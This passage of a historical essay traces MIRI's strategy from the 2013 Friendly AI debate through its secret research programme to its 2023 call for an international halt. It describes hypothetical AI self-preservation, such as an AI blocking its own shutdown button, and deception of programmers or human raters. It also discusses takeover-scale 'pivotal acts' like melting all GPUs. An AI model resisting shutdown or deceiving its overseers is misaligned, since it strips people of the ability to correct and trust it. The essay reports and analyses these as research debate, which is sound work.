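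Amodei thought people would catch this. They could ask the AI what it expected to happen with and without the mysterious component, and the two futures would soon look very different. Yudkowsky answered that this would work unless somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because they thought an AI without long-term plans would be safer. Steinhardt found this objection strange, and Karnofsky said that nobody was proposing specific constraints. But Yudkowsky's example does show how two sensible precautions can defeat each other when different people add them at different times. Yudkowsky compared the whole approach to whack-a-mole. Almost any goal gives a powerful AI reasons to gain resources and avoid interference, so new dangers would keep appearing until somebody gave it the right goals.

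Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see what an AI was thinking more easily than he expected. Amodei called this "the linchpin" of the debate. He and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine an AI that only answered questions. Yudkowsky thought researchers looked for methods that worked before trying to understand them, and that if understanding proved difficult, they used the methods without it.

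### Who could use MIRI's work, and when

These views have very different implications for an organisation that will not build an AI itself. If Yudkowsky was right, its results had to be ready before a careful project, which did not exist yet, chose its design. A project that had already chosen a design could use only parts of them. If Steinhardt was right, almost any builder might use the research, and each new result would give outsiders more time to persuade builders.

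Steinhardt developed his view in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) also published. He wanted researchers to start with existing systems and move gradually to more complex ones instead of guessing what an AGI would look like. He thought they were ready to work on turning what people want into precise specifications, but he did not think decision theory was likely to matter. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He imagined an AI with a small, formally verified core, surrounded by whatever methods worked for vision and movement. He modeled this on seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which runs alongside ordinary unverified software. Someone using learned components from elsewhere could use research on such a core, but would still have to design the AI around it.

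Karnofsky still thought, as he had in 2012, that better tools should come first. Trying to solve the philosophical problems by pure theory seemed "kind of weird" to him when later researchers would have an actual AI to experiment on. He believed Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. He therefore thought MIRI could contribute most by convincing AI researchers that the danger was real.

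Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an AGI five years earlier. He expected only 10% of the work to be specifying the AI's goals, and the other 90% to be building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that it kept them. Much of the knowledge from that 90% would help anyone who wanted to build an AGI, so he thought it was dangerous to produce results that everyone could use. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments in control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that governments could understand AI at all.

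They also disagreed about how to hand over a problem. Amodei thought MIRI only had to explain in plain English what it wanted and why it mattered, because academics were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve between 50% and 80% of a problem before anyone else could take it up. He valued the Löbian obstacle so highly because it was precise enough for other people to work on, though he said it might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a huge obstacle, but had taken this to mean it was a minor one.

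They then tried another problem, in which Yudkowsky asked for an AI that can modify itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed running any program with an added rule that it must stop whenever a certain input equals one. Yudkowsky objected that this rule was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it. If the AI's goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible, being switched off means a lower stack, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the button. Steinhardt now understood the problem but thought people would have to solve several others first. Even a Stanford computer scientist who wanted to help had needed a long conversation to understand the question. This supports Yudkowsky's low expectations of explaining these problems in plain English, and suggests that MIRI needed many more conversations like this one.

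### What happened afterwards

By 2016 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he and Steinhardt were advising Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy. They and two others reviewed MIRI's recent papers for it. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's strongest AIs, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, though it called its view of the research's relevance tentative.

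The same year, the four advisers and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (MIRI 2016). Amodei explained his approach the following summer, according to jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). He thought the best safety research also solved present-day problems, so that researchers could test it as they went. His group had trained AIs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second program learned to predict their answers and requested more only when it was unsure. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, which made him one of the people who would decide which safety research a leading AI company used.

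His work contradicts one of Yudkowsky's predictions. When Steinhardt said that people had good reasons to solve the problem of specifying goals, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. The work appeared less than four years later. But Yudkowsky had also warned that an AI that learns what people approve of will learn everything that makes them approve, including being fooled, and a program that predicts which clip people prefer still has that problem.

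Yudkowsky also thought neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt immediately corrected him, calling them "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky expected commercial AIs to stay well below human levels of abstraction, but today's language models do not. Steinhardt predicted that an AI would learn human moral concepts in order to predict people, but that nothing would connect those concepts to its actions. This describes language models fairly well. They pick up such concepts by learning to predict text, and developers then train them further to act on them.

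Yudkowsky's view has held up better on the point that Amodei called the linchpin. Researchers still cannot reliably explain how a large network reaches its answers, and companies use these networks anyway.

Companies also now do roughly what Yudkowsky thought would not work: they train a powerful system first and add much of its safety afterwards. The resulting systems are good enough for more than a billion people to use. But Yudkowsky had granted in 2013 that an AI might pass every test its makers could think of. He was predicting what it would do once it was much more powerful than they were.

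## What the institute did after 2013, and who builds AI now

By mid-2014 MIRI was confident enough in its turn to mathematics to expand it. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) listed MIRI's goals for the next six to twelve months as more Friendly AI research, more researchers, and $1.7 million in donations for the year. It included no step toward writing an AI. MIRI would leave most public outreach to university groups and Stuart Russell. Their outreach had led AI researchers to begin asking what they and their students could do about the problem, and MIRI wanted to have an answer ready.

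### Theory for other people to use

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called an AI "aligned" if it was smarter than people and reliably pursued beneficial goals. They proposed research that would make such an AI easier to design later. They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that mattered more for making an AI safe than for making it intelligent.

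Soares and Fallenstein also wanted to work on problems that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. This partly answers Shulman's 2013 argument that fast AIs could do a small team's work in weeks. The two agreed that AIs might do much of the research. But an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design AIs that do not deceive them, so people would have to solve that problem first.

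One of their problems concerns an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern, and at first the AI also pictures the world as made of atoms. Later it learns that atoms have nuclei and rebuilds its picture. Nothing in the new picture is labelled "carbon", so the AI has to work out that the goal referred to atoms with six protons. In June 2015 Soares warned that the AI might decide that none of these atoms is true carbon and search the whole universe for some. He said that he could not write a program that reliably made diamond even with unlimited computing power, and diamond is much easier to define than human values.

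Soon after Nate Soares replaced Muehlhauser as executive director, he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked how likely MIRI was to create the first AGI that could program better than any human. "Not great," he replied, adding that "MIRI is not attempting to build an AGI". Less than two years earlier, Yudkowsky had still insisted that it should try. When another reader asked whether MIRI ever would, Soares said it might consider designing AI systems if it first developed a theory of ideal agents, then a theory of agents with realistic limits, and then a way to make reliable systems in practice, all before anyone else got close to AGI. "I currently find this scenario unlikely," he wrote.

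Soares said that MIRI was short of people, not money. It had three researchers and a fourth on the way. Wei Dai asked him whether MIRI's theories might help others build an unfriendly AI. Soares accepted that risk. He wrote that he would rather have ten years and systems with solid foundations than twenty years and systems made from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He saw only two routes to a good outcome, an aligned AGI or a great deal of global coordination, and he thought the first was slightly more promising.

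### A trusted project to build a limited AI

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) published a detailed account of how it thought humanity might survive AGI. It reasoned backwards from a good future to what people could do now:

1. Humanity needs a long, stable period in which to work out what future it wants.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe.
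3. The likeliest way to end it soon enough is with a technology that an AGI helps to develop.
4. That takes a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
5. A "strategically adequate project" has to build this AGI, with enough of a lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.
6. The builders have to choose early on a kind of AI whose workings they can understand.

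MIRI placed its own research at the sixth step. In this account, other groups would build AGI, and MIRI hoped to "share new insights and techniques with leading or up-and-coming developer groups" and give AGI developers "an easier and clearer shot" at making their first systems safe.

The AI was also much more modest than the one Yudkowsky had described in 2004, which was to act on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. MIRI now thought anyone who rushed to settle humanity's long-term future would make catastrophic mistakes. It wanted the first AGI to have as few abilities as possible, because each additional ability would make it harder to align.

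But the project MIRI thought should build AGI closely resembled the team it had once wanted for itself. The project would need strong security, secrecy about its research, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and a heavy emphasis on alignment. In his 2012 list, Muehlhauser had asked for trustworthiness and altruism for much the same reasons. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold". It thought that anyone from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration might develop AGI, and did not say whether it was a candidate itself.

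MIRI was also hiring programmers again. It wanted about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and was generally happy to pay excellent applicants "whatever salary they would need". In 2004 the Institute had asked donors for a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The first engineers, hired to run experiments rather than to write an AGI, were Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, who had restated Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition for specialists in 2010.

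### The private research programme

Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but now had work for good engineers from many backgrounds. The engineers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions.

The most ambitious aim was "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps that each slightly reduce the network's errors. The resulting networks work, but nobody designed their inner workings, which are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. If it succeeded, people could build an AGI from that method, so the programme was closer to the old plan than the reasoning of 2013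 had been.

Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be used for practical tasks like sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. Their purpose was "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians had been in 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He hoped MIRI could do the same for alignment and pass the concepts on "to those who will need it before AGI is built and deployed".

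From 2018, MIRI kept most of this research private, releasing results only when it explicitly decided to. Soares compared two discoveries to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large a computer's rounding errors might be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory alone did not let computers recognise cats, but it was central to the development of the machine learning that now does. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

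Soares also thought secrecy helped researchers think. They had been avoiding whole areas because an idea there might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The Institute's earlier secrecy had been a precaution against rivals, but Soares now defended secrecy partly as a way to work faster.

He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. He expected these costs to be substantial, and wrote that they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. He announced, for example, that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which had led to the Löbian obstacle. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but until then nobody outside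 MIRI could check the solution.

About a year after setting its goal of ten new research staff, MIRI had a net gain of only two. The MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris said in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, in November 2019, that he spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. He interviewed engineers, taught at workshops for computer scientists, and managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months. He had also gone on a five-day road trip to meet readers of a popular blog. He spent the other half of his time thinking about "various kinds of math" and writing related programs, but he could not give details.

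The programme did not last much longer. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others explored new ideas. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly described "less concrete progress than we expected".

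MIRI later made another attempt, or continued this one. When MIRI (2025) asked for donations, an employee giving a personal opinion wrote that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which involved many people, had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee still thought it had been the right bet.

### Whether MIRI meant to build an AI in those years

People who knew MIRI well disagree about what the private programme was for. The argument began when Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, criticised the plan of about 2013 "to build a world-altering Friendly AI". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that this had been the main plan. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered them trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a field that could help, and improve the judgement of those who would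 make the important decisions.

Even Habryka made an exception for the years of confidential research, which he understood much less well. He thought MIRI had done that research "possibly in an attempt to maybe just build an aligned AI system". But he objected to treating such a plan as common knowledge.

Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI's research team in 2015, remembered discussions there of "pivotal acts", actions large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with an AI. One example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. When Taylor suggested using an AI to make billions of dollars, she was told that "it has to be much bigger than that to fix the game board". She was sure MIRI thought a pivotal act would need an aligned AGI. She was less sure how far MIRI expected to carry one out itself, and thought the secrecy made this hard to know.

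Dai thought a modified form of the old plan had survived, with a limited AI instead of one that would look after the whole future. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building something.

MIRI's own documents support the narrower conclusion that it had not firmly decided to build the AI itself. Between 2017 and 2020 it said that a trusted project should build a limited AGI, and that it wanted to help such a project. Soares wrote in 2018 that he was not keen to press MIRI's ideas on anyone until they were clearer, unless "a project with a commitment to the common good" and a proper concern for security "comes knocking". But MIRI was looking for a new way to make AIs and knew of no suitable project to give it to. If the research had succeeded and no such project had approached it, MIRI would have had to reconsider.

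### What outsiders made of the research

Open Philanthropy had funded much of this work without being convinced by it. In 2017 the head of its technical AI safety research assessed the part of the 2014 agenda on describing ideal reasoning and decision-making. The usual case for this work is that people who do not understand how an AI should reason will make mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he put the chance that this research would be very helpful at only about 10%.

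He first doubted that the work would be useful. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI. AIXI, the best-known example, had inspired a couple of accomplished researchers but had not led to practical designs. Few AI researchers admired the work, and even some who took the risks seriously did not. He gave it about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He halved this estimate because he expected other methods to succeed at alignment, especially training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, as Christiano had proposed.

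He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy that few philosophers had noticed, so a lack of admirers did not always mean the work was bad. He had also received comments from MIRI staff and expected some of his views to turn out wrong.

Soares answered this kind of criticism in a 2018 essay, although he did not address it to Open Philanthropy. He agreed that machine learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories, but wrote that "they're not supposed to". A few years earlier, nobody could write down a sensible way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and by then MIRI could. He valued being less confused about the problem more than the algorithm for assigning the probabilities. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notes on his discoveries about electricity, which became easy for others to use only after James Clerk Maxwell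 turned them into equations.

This is a fair defence of basic research, which often looks useless at first, but it is harder to accept from people who also thought that time was short. Soares needed MIRI's equations before AGI arrived, so he could not leave them to someone in the next generation, as Faraday could.

### More money, but no plan to build

By 2020 MIRI had far more money to spend than it ever did as the Singularity Institute. Its spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, more than 200 times what the 2004 fund drive raised. Open Philanthropy funded much of the growth. It gave $500,000 in 2016 and began a three-year grant in 2017, with instalments of $1.25 million. According to Longterm Wiki, it awarded MIRI another $7.7 million in April 2020, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Revenue reached $25.6 million in 2021, partly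 because Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, donated several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency.

In 2011 the Institute told Karnofsky that a Friendly AI project might cost several million dollars a year. By 2020 MIRI was spending that much, but it still had not started one. It decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it had enough money and did not yet have a plan to present to donors.

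So a shortage of money cannot explain why the plan did not revive after 2017, though it may help explain the early years. Nobody can tell what Yudkowsky would have done with $7 million in 2004, when he was less pessimistic and had few rivals. But when the Institute gave its estimate in 2011, it said it would first need the right groundwork and the right team. By 2020 it could pay for a team, but its leaders thought their latest attempt at the groundwork had failed.

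The cost of building AI had also changed. The Institute had estimated the cost of a small team, without the hardware that the successful methods turned out to need. Leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year, much of it on computing power. A company that spends $3 billion a year spends more than $8 million a day, which is more than MIRI's entire budget for 2020.

### How others took up building

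DeepMind, the first of today's leading AI companies, had early links to the Institute. Dai cites an article reporting that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg to the idea of AGI. Yudkowsky also made an introduction to Peter Thiel, then one of the Institute's main donors, before Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Dai could not find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

MIRI's links to OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly through people who worked on safety. Paul Christiano, who took part in MIRI's first mathematical workshop in 2012, was at OpenAI by 2018, when Soares praised him for working directly on the core problems. Amodei, who criticized MIRI in 2013, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI in 2020, when he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

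Dai went further and argued that the Institute's plan had "predictably inspired others" to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI was separate from his telling everyone how important AI would be. The second may well have brought AGI closer, but the commenter doubted that DeepMind's founders had been trying to beat the Institute, since they probably expected it to fail. Legg's 2008 comments support the commenter, since he already doubted that the Institute would finish first.

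### The call for an international halt

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. It had since lost hope that anyone would find the technical solution in time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI thought they would. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking attendees to estimate the chance of doom.

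MIRI wanted governments to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but knew of no plan with a better chance.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on its research, thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. She expected technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies to achieve more over the next few years than a campaign for strict regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares had moved furthest in the other direction and no longer thought that people at their present level of intelligence should try to align a superintelligence. They wanted humanity to make people smarter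 first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

The two men made the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a wide audience. They argue that companies train their AIs instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what the AIs will want. The rest is the Institute's old argument that slightly wrong goals would be fatal and nobody would get a second attempt. They conclude that no company or country can safely win the race, and that governments must agree to stop it and be ready to enforce the agreement.

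Yudkowsky dismissed a ban in 2001 because he expected cheap computers to be enough to build an AI. The strongest AIs have instead needed enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect, so a ban on large training runs is more practical than he once thought. That may change, because better algorithms usually reduce the computing power that a given ability requires, and MIRI itself fears that AGI may need few further advances in algorithms.

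### Dai's case against the old plan

Dai thinks the old plan was a mistake even if alignment had turned out to be easy, whereas most people who defend it today would say it was worth a try because nobody knew how hard alignment was. In Dai's view, a small, secretive team could not have found all the hidden flaws in its own design. Cautious members would never have been confident enough to switch the AI on, which would have made the project pointless. Switching it on anyway would have been reckless, and the team would have been making a decision for the whole world that most people, had they known, would not have trusted it to make.

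Dai again compared the problem with cryptography, where proofs still turn out to be faulty even though the field is simpler than Friendliness and has many more people checking them. A team that needed both speed and secrecy could not have used even this imperfect kind of review.

One commenter answered that the plan's supporters had always known it was very bad but had thought every alternative was worse. The commenter argued that a large international project would also rely on disputed philosophy, miss hidden problems, and give a few people enormous power. Dai proposed delaying AI and first producing more exceptionally intelligent people, by methods such as embryo selection. The commenter thought that more geniuses would speed up both dangerous AI and alignment, because most of today's geniuses do not work on safety.

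Another participant thought that a team could try to solve the problem and build nothing if it failed. Habryka believed this was roughly what had happened. He was reminded of Shulman's hope for a team that could "halt, melt, and catch fire", and gave MIRI credit for changing direction when its research did not work. But Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might have destroyed the world itself. MIRI's decision in 2020 to give up a research programme that its leaders already thought was failing is weak evidence against this fear, because it would be much harder to refuse to switch on a finished AI that they believed was safe.
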